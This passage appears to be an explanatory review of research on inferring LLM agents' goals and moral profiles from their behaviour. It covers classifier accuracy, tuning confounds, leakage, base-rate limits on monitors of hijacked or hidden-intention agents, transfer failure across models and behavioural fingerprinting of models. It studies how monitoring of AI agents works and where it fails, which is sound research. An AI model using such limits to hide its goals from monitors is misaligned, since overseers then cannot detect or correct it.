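Together, the LSTM for motivations and the transformer for moral profiles identified the full character in 34.0% of test episodes, which Starace and Soule note is 12.2 times the chance level of 1 in 36. Most of that improvement comes from identifying the motivation, which is the easier task. Knowing the motivation for certain multiplies the chance level by four, and predicting the moral profile contributes the remaining factor of about three. When the combined system got the character wrong, it nearly always had the right motivation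 and the wrong moral profile.

### Comparing the two in bits

It is hard to compare 99% on a four-way choice with 34% on a nine-way choice. Starace and Soule use mutual information, which measures how far a prediction reduces the observer's uncertainty. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ before any prediction is its entropy:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For four equally likely motivations the entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and for nine equally likely moral profiles it is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. If $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's prediction, the mutual information is

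$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{Y})$$

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the prediction. Mutual information therefore equals the entropy for a perfect classifier, which leaves no uncertainty, and zero for one that guesses at random, which leaves all of it.

Mutual information also depends on which mistakes a classifier makes. Suppose two classifiers are each right about the motivation half the time. The first always narrows the choice to the correct pair, such as wealth or wanderlust, and picks one at random. It leaves one bit of uncertainty and so provides one bit of information. The second spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong motivations. It leaves 1.79 bits of uncertainty and so provides only 0.21 bits of information.

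Starace and Soule report recovering 1.95 of 2.00 bits (about 97%) for the motivations and 0.52 of 3.17 bits (about 16%) for the moral profiles. The first share is roughly six times the second (6.1 in the paper). An observer who knows the predicted moral profile still has 2.65 bits of uncertainty about the true one, as much as if about six profiles were equally likely.

Still, 0.52 bits is more than an accuracy of 34% guarantees. If the errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong profiles, the same accuracy would give about 0.27 bits, so the wrong answers must carry some information. For example, a classifier that mistakes lawful evil for chaotic evil correctly identifies the agent as evil.

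These figures measure the information the classifiers extracted, which cannot exceed what the agents' trajectories contain and may be much less. The agents' behaviour therefore reveals at least roughly half a bit about their moral profiles, and a better classifier might find more. We can't tell from this figure how much information is missing from the behaviour itself.

### Why the moral profiles were harder

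Starace and Soule argue that one action can fit several moral outlooks. For example, a lawful good character might free a prisoner out of duty, a neutral good one out of compassion, a lawful neutral one because the rules require it, and a true neutral one to keep things in balance.

Some of this overlap comes from the design of the game. An encounter offers only three options, one of which is to put off the decision, and closely related profiles can have identical scores for all three, in which case two agents that play different characters perfectly will do the same thing. The objects, by contrast, give the four motivations different scores, and each motivation prompt specifies what kind of item the agent should want. The moral profile prompts only refer the model to the rulebook's definitions. If Llama 3.1-8B plays lawful good and neutral good characters alike, no observer could tell them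 apart. Starace and Soule acknowledge that some of the profiles may leave behaviour underspecified by design. The sixfold gap therefore applies to these nine labels in this game, and it may be larger or smaller for other ways of describing an agent's values.

In the final results, the classifier's mistakes tend towards True Neutral, and it recognises evil characters more easily than good ones. Starace and Soule explain the difference between good and evil characters using moral philosophy's distinction between negative and positive duties. Breaking a negative duty, such as the duty not to betray someone, requires a particular act, while a positive duty, such as helping others, can be met in many ways, some of which look like ordinary politeness or obedience to rules. Exploiting a prisoner therefore narrows down the character more than helping one does. The tendency towards True Neutral also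 fits this account, since a character without firm commitments could plausibly do almost anything and is a natural guess when the evidence is unclear.

The direction of the errors, however, depends on how the classifier was trained. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different training procedure, the classifier almost never predicted True Neutral and identified only 1% of True Neutral agents correctly. It tended to assign unclear cases to evil profiles instead. Evil characters were easier to recognise in both versions, so that finding looks more reliable than the direction of the errors.

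Starace and Soule themselves raise a rival explanation. Developers train models such as Llama 3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless. When such a model plays an evil character, it may hedge, hesitate or overact, and a classifier could learn to spot these signs. The classifier would then be detecting a conflict between the prompt and the model's training, and might fail on an agent that pursued evil goals without that conflict.

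Research on role-playing supports the first step of this explanation, that models play evil characters differently from good ones. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading language models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model scored the performances, deducting points whenever one didn't match the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models already struggled to play characters who were merely selfish.

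Yi and colleagues found that models often failed at playing villains by replacing subtle malice with crude aggression. In one scene, two scheming rulers test each other in conversation. GLM-4.6, the model with the best scores for villains, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. Agents that play evil this way would be easy to detect, but a classifier trained on them would learn little about patient, deceptive agents.

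Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because some models known for strong safety training ranked low at playing villains. Those models differ from the others in many ways, so the ranking is weak evidence about the cause. Comparing the same model before and after a stage of training is more informative. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They scored a model on moral and immoral characters after it had learned to follow instructions, and again after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The average for moral characters rose from 19.70 to 25.42, while the average for immoral characters rose only from 15.37 to 17.79. The gap grew from 4.33 points (misprinted in the paper as 4.53) to 7.63.

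One component of that average measures how faithful the performance is to the character. Preference training improved the model's storytelling overall, but its faithfulness score for immoral characters fell from 13.44 to 7.01. For moral characters, the score rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67. Neither study included Llama 3.1-8B, and neither tested whether a classifier could use the resulting traces to identify evil characters.

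Starace and Soule give several reasons to doubt that safety training explains their result. First, the classifier recognised motivations almost perfectly for evil agents too, which they would not expect if safety training had badly disrupted those agents' behaviour. This argument is weak, because safety training could stop an agent from exploiting a prisoner without affecting whether it picks up an idol. Second, accuracy differs among the three evil profiles, whereas a uniform distortion should affect all three equally. But safety training might not affect them equally, since a ruthless official may be easier for a model to play than a sadist. Finally, they had removed the episodes in which agents strayed furthest from their characters, although milder hedging could remain in the rest.

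They accept that these arguments don't settle the matter. The two explanations make different predictions for a model with little or no safety training. Evil characters should become harder to recognise if the classifier relies on traces of that training, but remain easy to recognise if it relies on what the characters do.

### Is the limit due to recurrent networks?

Starace and Soule conclude that recurrent networks are limited to about 24% by how they process a sequence, not by a lack of data. If so, an observer who wants to infer an agent's values should choose a transformer. The main evidence is that the transformer reached 34.0%, but their first comparison of architectures gave a different ranking. The scores are for identifying the full character, but they are close to the accuracy on moral profiles because the predicted motivations are almost always right.

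| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on 36 characters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM predicting all 36 characters directly | 1.79 | 25.0% |
| Transformer | 21.4 | 21.5% |
| Two-stage classifier | 2.31 | 20.6% |
| LSTM with separate outputs for motivation and moral profile | 1.86 | 20.4% |
| Recurrent network with a router and specialists | 5.55 | 19.8% |
| Larger bidirectional LSTM with richer text embeddings | 7.70 | 19.6% |

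The transformer scored lower than the best recurrent network, even though it had twelve times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If the transformer's way of processing sequences were enough to get past the limit, it should have done so here.

On the final data, the untuned transformer averaged 28.4% over three training runs, about seven points above its earlier score. The architecture can't explain the rise, since it was a transformer both times, but the data and the training procedure had changed. The best recurrent network might have gained just as much from the same changes.

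The rest of the improvement came from hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training. Starace and Soule tried every combination of three changes: a narrower network, larger batches of training examples, and a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the parameters smaller. They trained each combination three times from different random starting points. The lower learning rate and narrower network together raised accuracy to 34.0%. They report this search only for the transformer.

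Another set of runs on the same data shows how much settings can matter. A transformer scored 29.3% with its standard settings, but 11.0%, no better than chance, when the learning rate was doubled. This 18-point difference within a single architecture is larger than the supposed 10-point difference between architectures. Someone who had tried only the higher learning rate might have concluded that transformers cannot infer moral profiles at all.

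Even among the good settings, small differences mean little. Two versions of the transformer tied at 32.5% on the validation data, the episodes set aside for choosing between versions. Starace and Soule broke the tie with a second measure, which averages performance over the nine profiles. The version they chose scored 34.0% on the test data, and the other scored about 32.4%. Choosing on validation data is sound practice, but such a close choice suggests that one or two points of the final figure are luck.

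The two kinds of network also had different inputs. Starace and Soule gave the transformer only the steps at which an encounter or object was active, while the recurrent networks also received steps on which the agent just walked from room to room. Those walking steps give little evidence of whether a character is good or evil. Removing them could help any classifier, particularly one that has to retain information about an early encounter over a long walk.

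Starace and Soule also rule out the explanation that the recurrent networks were too small, because the one with 5.55 million parameters did worse than the one with 1.79 million. But these networks differ in more than size. The larger one first assigns an episode to one of five groups of profiles, then passes it to a specialist for that group. The specialist can't correct a wrong assignment, and Starace and Soule themselves blame such errors for the larger network's low score. A network may also do worse because it is too large. Narrowing the transformer, with no other change, raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 32.3%, which suggests that the wider version was learning accidental details of the roughly 7,200 training episodes. A smaller or more carefully tuned LSTM might have improved as well.

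An earlier version of the paper reported a higher accuracy for the transformer, 48.9%, and attributed it to a nine-stage curriculum that began with pairs of opposites, such as lawful good and chaotic evil, and ended with all 36 characters. As described there, the procedure split the data into training and validation sets afresh at each stage. An episode used for training at one stage could therefore be used for validation at a later one, which inflates the measured accuracy. The revised procedure splits the data once and holds back the test episodes throughout. Under that procedure, the curriculum scored 28.2%, slightly below the 29.3% for ordinary training. When Starace and Soule also froze the network's early layers in the later stages, as in the original method, accuracy fell to 11.6%. The new way of splitting the data is a likely reason for the drop from 48.9%, though other details of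 the data also changed.

Machine learning researchers have mistaken differences in tuning for differences in architecture before. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared LSTMs with two newer recurrent designs that had better published results at predicting text. All three had the same number of parameters and the same automatic search for good settings. They were scored on perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM reached 58.3 on a standard collection of news text, against 59.7 and 62.2 for the newer designs. Earlier LSTMs, some with more parameters, had scored between 69 and 83. Melis and colleagues thought one of the newer designs had most likely led earlier because its inventors had tuned it more thoroughly than others had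 tuned the LSTM.

Unequal tuning can also exaggerate a real difference. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, studied optimizers, the procedures that adjust a language model's parameters during training. Developers of new optimizers had claimed theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one. When Wen and colleagues tuned all the optimizers carefully, the speedup was smaller than claimed, and it shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

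The transformer's lead over recurrent networks on the moral profiles could come from its architecture or from differences in data and tuning. A fair test would give an LSTM the same final episodes, the same filtered steps and the same search over settings. If the LSTM still levelled off near 24%, the case for architecture would be much stronger. If it came close to 34%, architecture would matter little for this task.

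## What can make a high accuracy misleading?

Starace and Soule reported 98% to 100% accuracy on the four motivations, but they trained and tested their classifiers only on episodes in which the agent had acted in character. They had also written the game's objects to separate the motivations.

### Selecting the episodes

Starace and Soule kept an episode only if its consistency score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was at least 0.7. They calculated this score by adding up the scores for the agent's choices and dividing by the maximum possible total.

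This kind of selection can raise accuracy without improving the classifier. Suppose agents act on their assigned motivation in 60 of 100 episodes and behave in a way that fits no particular motivation in the other 40. A classifier that is always right about the 60 and guesses among four motivations for the 40 gets 60 + 10 = 70 episodes right on average. If the researchers discard the 40, the same classifier scores 100%.

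Nobody can check how large this effect was, because Starace and Soule didn't store the episodes that failed the filter. It may have been small for the motivations. Encounters fill 81% of the rooms and objects only 15%, so if every choice earns the same number of points, objects account for about a sixth of the total. An agent could then get every object wrong and still pass. The filter mainly tests whether the agent followed its moral profile. Even among the agents that passed, the best classifier recognised the moral profile only about a third of the time.

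The design of the objects probably matters more. The near-perfect accuracy shows that an observer can identify an agent's motivation from its record if the agent acts on one of four known motivations and the objects it meets were written to distinguish them. It doesn't show how often agents act on the motivation in their prompt, or whether an observer could identify the motivation in an ordinary task. If the cheapest train is also the fastest, for example, an agent's decision to book it doesn't show whether the agent was trying to save money or time.

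Starace and Soule also dropped episodes with fewer than 25 recorded steps, because the motivation classifier needed at least that many. A direct walk between opposite corners of the grid takes 18 moves, so this rule could remove the most efficient runs by agents in a hurry.

Starace and Soule defend the consistency filter by arguing that a label is only useful if it affects what the agent does. If an agent told to seek wealth ignores every treasure, "wealth" is a poor description of its behaviour, and a classifier that gives another answer may be right. They also consider the filter a stronger check than having someone judge the behaviour afterwards, because the scoring is part of the game's design. They applied the filter before they knew that evil characters were easier to recognise, so they can't have adjusted it to produce that result.

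This is a good defence if the question is how much an agent's behaviour reveals about a goal it really acts on. It doesn't apply to monitoring, because computing the consistency score requires knowing the agent's assigned character, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

The filter is also a weak safeguard against safety training overriding an evil character. The chaotic evil agent that reported the prison warden scored 0.9 out of 1 for that choice, and the filter won't reliably remove such episodes if they score that high.

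### Leakage

A classifier can also score well by using information it shouldn't have, which researchers call leakage. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, cites a running survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had found leakage in 648 papers across 30 fields by mid-2024.

In the dungeon game, the question that the agent asks on each turn is the most obvious thing that could make a high accuracy misleading. The classifier also reads this question, which Starace and Soule told the agent to base on its motivation and moral profile. Some questions reveal the motivation almost as plainly as a label would. For example, one agent asked what a sceptre was worth, and another asked whether anything blocked the way north.

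The questions can't be the only source of the high accuracy, however. An LSTM that never received them identified the motivation 99.7% of the time when 30% of rooms had encounters, and 99.9% of the time when 81% did. Adding the questions left the figure at 99.9%. The game places each room's contents at random, so the contents alone don't reveal the agent's motivation, and most of the signal probably comes from what the agent chose to do. A cleaner test would give the classifier only the choices, coded as numbers, and measure how far its accuracy fell.

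Whether an agent's questions count as leakage depends on what the accuracy is meant to show. If an observer can read a deployed agent's messages, it is reasonable to use the questions in them. But a classifier that relies on those questions is not inferring goals from actions alone, and it may fail on an agent that phrases its questions differently.

Leakage also occurs when information from the test cases gets into training. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran classifiers with and without each of several such mistakes, on the same split of the data, and compared their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised AUC by 1.5 percentage points on average, and using the test labels to choose the input features raised it by 1.9. Using the test cases only to rescale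 the inputs made almost no difference.

The effect of copied cases also depended on the classifier. It was 2.6 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and 0.7 points for logistic regression, which fits one simple formula to all of them. Roth found a similar pattern across 2,047 datasets. Rescaling with the test data changed AUC by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while trying several versions of a classifier and reporting the best test score raised AUC by 0.040. Both studies used tables of data, and the effects may differ in size for long sequences of text and actions.

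The revised procedure of Starace and Soule, with its single split and separate test set, avoids the more damaging of these mistakes.

### What is new in the test

Even without leakage, a test measures performance only on cases like those in the test set. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a made-up example of how this can mislead. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Researchers record each person ten times and train a classifier to diagnose the disease from walking speed. If they hold out one recording at a time, the classifier has been trained on nine others from the same person, so it scores 100% by recognising the person. If they hold out one person at a time, it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and scores about 50%.

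A high accuracy can be misleading when a system is tested on the same people it was trained on. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, examined a system that recognises gestures made to rescue drones, with a reported accuracy above 99%. Its developers had filmed six people and put a random 10% of the samples in the test set, so the same people appeared in both training and testing. Varga didn't retrain the system, so its accuracy on strangers, whom a rescue drone will mostly meet, remains unknown.

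Tests of goal inference can be put in a rough order of strictness:

| What is new in the test | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Another run by a character used in training | The observer can identify the goals of familiar agents in a familiar setting |
| Agents | A character with a differently worded prompt, or with a new mix of preferences | The method works on other agents of the same general kind |
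| Environments | Different objects, or a different task | The method doesn't depend on particular objects or places |
| Underlying models | The same characters run by another language model | The method doesn't depend on one model's habits |

Starace and Soule's main results come from new episodes, but all 36 characters appear in both the training and the test data, and every agent with a given motivation has the same sentences in its prompt. The classifier may therefore have learned how Llama 3.1-8B responds to four pieces of text, much as the classifier in the walking example learned to recognise four people. Testing it on reworded prompts would show whether it had learned something more general. Starace and Soule could also run a stricter test on their existing data by leaving one of the 36 characters out of training and checking whether the classifier still identified its motivation.

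A classifier that passes one of these tests may still fail another. One that works for a new underlying model in the same dungeon might still depend on the idol and the Wheel of Time. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested a model on both tasks and underlying models that it hadn't been trained on, but their model predicts whether an agent will succeed, not the agent's objective. Starace and Soule also tested their classifiers on other underlying models, and accuracy was much lower.

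Random splits can't reveal these failures, because they put the same agents, objects and models in both the training and test data. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that even when the test agents are new to the classifier, its developers may adjust the method after seeing how it performs on them. The safest remedies are to set the test data aside from the start, or to repeat the study with a plan registered in advance.

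### Structured Machine Theory of Mind

Doering and colleagues used several of these stricter tests in their work on simulated pedestrians. Their map has 24 possible destinations, four for each of six activities, such as studying, eating or exercising. Each agent has fixed preferences and a list of places it believes are open. In fact every place is open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. For each trip, the simulator draws an activity from the agent's preferences, picks a destination for it from the places the agent believes are open, and generates a route close to the shortest one. The ground truth therefore includes the agent's desires, beliefs and destination.

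Their model first estimates the agent's desires from ten past trips, and its beliefs from those trips and five recent ones. (If an agent used to visit a café often and has stopped, it may believe the café is closed.) The model then predicts the destination using only these estimates and the path so far, so researchers can change an estimate and see how the prediction changes.

Doering and colleagues trained the model on 2,040 trips by 15 agents. They tested it on 480 new trips by the same agents and 480 trips by agents with new preferences. The table gives the percentage of destinations each predictor got right. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

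| Predictor | Same agents, half the path | Same agents, full path | New agents, half the path | New agents, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured model | 36.3 | 55.6 | 36.1 | 56.9 |
| Current path only | 28.0 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 45.7 |
| Same training, without the restriction | 31.5 | 47.9 | 27.5 | 42.8 |

The structured model did as well on new agents as on familiar ones, which is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised where particular agents go. In a separate test on combinations of false beliefs absent from training, it scored 34.4% from half the path and 51.9% from the full path.

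The unrestricted model in the last row of the table learned from the same labels for desires and beliefs, but could also use past trips directly to predict the destination. It is the fairest comparison for the structured model, which beat it here. The ranking reversed in a separate check, when Doering and colleagues trained both models from five random starting points. The unrestricted model averaged 25.3% and the structured one 19.6%. The main benefit of the structure is that researchers can edit the estimates.

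Doering and colleagues also included a near-optimal reference, a Bayesian inverse planner built with knowledge of how the simulated agents walk and a prior based on the places each agent has visited. On new trips by familiar agents, the reference got 34.8% right at half the path and 93.1% at the full path. The structured model's 36.3% at half the path is about as good as could be expected, since several destinations still fit the route. It can slightly beat the reference because the reference's prior is only approximate. At the full path, however, the model misses much of the available information. They think this is partly because it averages over all the points on the route, which gives little weight to the final point, the destination itself. The model did slightly better with 90% of the path, at 58.5%, than with all of it.

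Starace and Soule have no near-optimal reference for the moral profiles, so their results don't show how much better a classifier could do. Such a reference is possible in a simulator because its designers know the exact rule that produces the behaviour, but nobody has such a rule for a language model.

#### Editing the inferred desires and beliefs

If the model has learned to use its estimates of an agent's desires properly, replacing them should change the predicted destination accordingly. Doering and colleagues found this effect when they replaced the desires inferred halfway along the path. Replacing them with equal preferences for the four destinations of another activity raised the total predicted probability of those destinations by 34 percentage points on average. A milder replacement, the average desires inferred for trips with that activity, raised it by about 15 points.

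Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. Marking the true destination as closed should lead the model to predict a different one, but its probability for the true destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. Trips by the same agent aren't independent, so Doering and colleagues also averaged the results for each agent. In that analysis, the drop was still clear for new agents but borderline for familiar ones (p = 0.052). Removing the belief estimates changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

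As a harder test, Doering and colleagues checked whether the edited model predicted what an agent with those desires or beliefs would do. They made the same change to the simulated agent and let it choose a new destination. The edited model's first choice matched the agent's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the data. The agent's choice was among the model's top five in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with about 21% for five destinations picked at random. The desire edits did best when the training data included many false beliefs. When false beliefs were rare, closing the original destination didn't reliably lower its probability.

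A high accuracy can mislead partly because closed places are uncommon in the main dataset. The model's estimates of whether an agent believes each place is open were right 76.1% of the time, but the agents believe that about 86% of the places are open, so always answering "open" would be right more often. Unlike that strategy, the model had some ability to identify the places believed closed. Overall accuracy hides this because most of the answers concern places believed open.

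### Rare goals

High accuracy can also mislead when an observer looks for a goal that few agents have. Suppose a classifier detects 98% of the agents with a certain goal and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 1% of 10,000 agents have the goal, the classifier flags 98 of those 100 agents and 198 of the other 9,900. Only 98 of the 296 flagged agents, or 33%, have the goal.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of agents has the goal, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

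$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses this formula to evaluate monitors of language model agents. The same classifier has a precision of 94% if a quarter of agents have the goal, as in a balanced test with four motivations, but only 5% if one agent in a thousand has it. An alarm may still be useful even when precision is low. In the 1% case, an agent that triggers the alarm is 33 times as likely to have the goal as an agent picked at random, which could justify a closer look at the agent but not shutting it down.

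Existing detectors do worse than the one in this example. They look for hijacked or failing agents rather than for goals, but the arithmetic is the same. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has an AUC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alarms are correct when 2% of trajectories contain an attack. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that catches 63% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs. At least 97% of its alarms were correct on the test data, where 87% of runs were failures, but only 25% would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that the share of correct alarms also collapses when language models look for hidden intentions in other models' answers and only 5% of those answers contain one.

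Precision also depends on what the innocent cases are like. With attacks still in 2% of trajectories, the hijacked-agent detector's precision was 11.7% when all the other trajectories were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases, which the detector was more likely to flag by mistake. An agent that looks for a cheap hotel because its user asked for one may be a hard case for a detector of wealth-seeking agents.

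Small test sets make it hard to show that false alarms are rare enough. If 1% of agents have a given goal and a classifier detects 98% of them, its false alarm rate must be about 0.11% or lower for 90% of its alarms to be right. In Starace and Soule's results, the classifier never labelled an agent with another motivation as seeking safety, but the test set had only about 1,170 episodes from such agents. Even if the actual false alarm rate were 0.26%, a test of that size would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. At that rate, if 1% of agents sought safety and the classifier caught them all, a fifth of its alarms would be wrong.

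Watching an agent for longer can help. In the example with 98% detection and 2% false alarms, a second alarm from another episode raises the probability that the agent has the goal from 33% to 96% if errors in the two episodes are independent, but often they aren't. If the classifier misclassifies a careful agent as one that wants safety, it will probably do so again in the next episode, and the second alarm will add very little evidence.

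## Do the results depend on the model that runs the agent?

Starace and Soule trained their classifiers on agents run by one language model, Llama 3.1-8B. When they applied them to agents run by three other models, the classifiers' accuracy at identifying the motivations fell from almost 100% to about 60%.

In this kind of study, "architecture" can mean the observer's network (such as the recurrent networks and transformers that Starace and Soule compared), the agent's underlying model, or the harness, which is the software around that model. The harness writes the prompts, offers the tools or actions, carries out the model's choices, reports the results and determines when the episode ends. In the dungeon game, for example, it makes the agent ask a question before each action. Changing either the underlying model or the harness can make an inference fail, but Starace and Soule changed only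 the underlying model.

### The transfer test

Starace and Soule chose Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are about the same size as Llama 3.1-8B, and Llama 3.3-70B, which is from the same family but much larger. (The number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions.) The two small models played each of the 36 characters 30 times, and the large one played each character 15 times. Starace and Soule scored only games that passed the consistency filter, and they did not retrain the classifiers.

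The table gives the recall for each motivation, which is the share of agents with that motivation that the classifier labelled correctly. The last two rows give overall accuracy. Chance accuracy is 0.25 for the motivations and 0.111 for the moral profiles.

| | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, wealth | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall, safety | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
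| Recall, wanderlust | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Recall, speed | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy, motivations | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, moral profiles | 0.340 | 0.164 | 0.215 | 0.114 |

The classifier still found nearly all the agents told to seek wealth, but it may have done so by labelling too many agents "wealth". A classifier that gave every agent that label would have a recall of 1.00 for wealth. Starace and Soule report recall but not which labels the misclassified agents received. If all the misclassified agents in Mistral-7B's games were labelled "wealth", only about 38% of the agents with that label would have been told to seek wealth.

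Recall for safety was 0.06, while blind guessing would give about 0.25, so the classifier was consistently giving these agents some other label.

Starace and Soule say that accuracy on the moral profiles falls to chance for all three models. That is right for Llama 3.3-70B, where the classifier labelled 99% of episodes lawful good. Accuracy for the other two is low but above chance, since random guessing on roughly a thousand games would rarely get more than 13% right.

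When a classifier gives the same answer for almost every episode, the cause may be a fault in the software that prepares the data. To check this, Starace and Soule processed games played by Llama 3.1-8B in exactly the same way as the new games. The classifier used all nine moral profiles, none for more than 19% of episodes, and identified the motivations with an accuracy of 1.00. A fault in data preparation therefore does not explain the classifier's failure on the other models.

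It is less clear why the classifier settled on lawful good. Starace and Soule think it falls back on a default answer when behaviour is too unfamiliar. But on Llama 3.1-8B's games, the classifier usually answered true neutral in unclear cases, so lawful good is an odd default. It is also unlikely that Llama 3.3-70B actually played every character as lawful good, because the games had passed a filter that mainly rewards acting on the assigned moral profile.

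The test also does not show whether safety training makes evil characters easier to recognise, because all the models had received such training. Accuracy was also so low that differences between the profiles mean little.

### The style of the agents' questions

The classifiers take the agents' questions as input, and the models phrase these differently. Llama 3.1-8B's questions averaged 14 words, Mistral-7B's 18, Qwen2.5-7B's 23 and Llama 3.3-70B's 41. Starace and Soule trained a small classifier to tell each new model's questions from those of Llama 3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.92 for Mistral-7B and 0.99 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3-70B, where 0.5 would mean the questions were indistinguishable. They also asked a language model which of the four models had written a given question, and it was right on 73% of 60 questions.

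Starace and Soule conclude that the classifiers failed because the new models' language differed too much from the training data. They don't think the new models were worse at playing their characters. In a blind comparison, a language model judged Llama 3.3-70B's choices to be among the most coherent and the most faithful to the moral profile. But the comparison covered only 12 items per model and didn't assess whether the agents acted on their motivations.

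The results for moral profiles are consistent with an effect of question style. Accuracy was highest for Mistral-7B, whose questions were most like Llama 3.1-8B's, and lowest for Llama 3.3-70B. This is weak evidence, because three models would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. The results for motivations don't fit this pattern, since Llama 3.3-70B had the longest questions and also the highest accuracy.

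A more direct test would use the classifier that Starace and Soule trained without the questions. If its accuracy also fell to about 60% on the other models, the wording of the questions could not be the main cause.

### Identifying the model from its behaviour

Models also behave differently on the same task. Several studies from 2026 show this by identifying an agent's underlying model from its trajectory, which researchers call fingerprinting. This work is mostly about security. A malicious website that identifies the model could choose an attack known to work on it, and a customer may want to check that a provider is supplying the model it advertises.

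Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script in each page recorded clicks, key presses and scrolling, from which they computed 41 features, such as the average pause between clicks and the share of clicks that landed on links. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well these features identified the model. Averaged over the models, the score was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The 96% in the paper's summary is the score for one easily recognised model on one set.

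Timing was the strongest clue to a model's identity. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, the classifier's performance fell sharply, but it largely recovered after retraining on traces with delays. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. More capable models were not noticeably easier or harder to identify.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, studied 24 models as coding agents and identified the right model from the agent's behaviour in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. They gave each agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the agent has to fix a bug, and only the second version includes an instruction to run the tests afterwards. In another, the first test run fails with a temporary error in the second version. In the third, the second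 version includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions. From the six trajectories, they computed 272 features, including whether the agent checked its work after its final edit and whether it investigated the error before trying again. They left out response times and model names.

Such habits could mislead someone trying to infer a goal. In one of their examples, three models fixed the same bug without being told to check the result. DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and reported back. Kimi K2.7 also reread the file after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests. An observer might conclude that only the last agent had been told to be careful, but all three had the same instructions.

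Models from the same family can also behave differently. Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, asked agents run by six models to copy awkward strings of characters into tool calls, which often failed, and recorded how the agents tried to repair them. Counts of each type of repair identified the model 77% of the time, and adding the order of the repairs raised this to 96%. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B split text into the same tokens and made the same initial errors, so those errors alone could not distinguish them, but their repairs did 93% of the time. The smaller model tended to make small changes, such as shortening the text, and get stuck in a loop, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting. A classifier trained on Llama 3.1-8B could therefore be expected to struggle with Llama 3.3-70B.

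*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents on a standard collection of real software bugs. A classifier identified the agent from its sequence of actions 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. For example, 60% of the Claude 4 agent's steps went from reading one file to reading another. Some agents differed in their harness as well as their model, so the 85.7% figure doesn't measure how recognisable the models are on their own.

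| Study | Models | What the observer used | Performance | Role of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 | Clicks, keys, scrolling and timing | 73–79% (average F1) | Near chance on a harness not used in training |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | Actions, results and messages in six set tasks | 91–99% | New reference data for each harness |
| Zhao, Wu and Zhang | 6 | Order of repairs after failed tool calls | 96% | One fixed harness |
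| Oderinwale | 9, in ten agents | Sequences of coding actions | 86% | Differs between some agents |

In these studies, the agents had the same tasks and the observer had to identify the model. Starace and Soule instead kept the model fixed and varied the goal, so their classifiers may have learned only how Llama 3.1-8B expresses each goal.

### How much comes from the harness?

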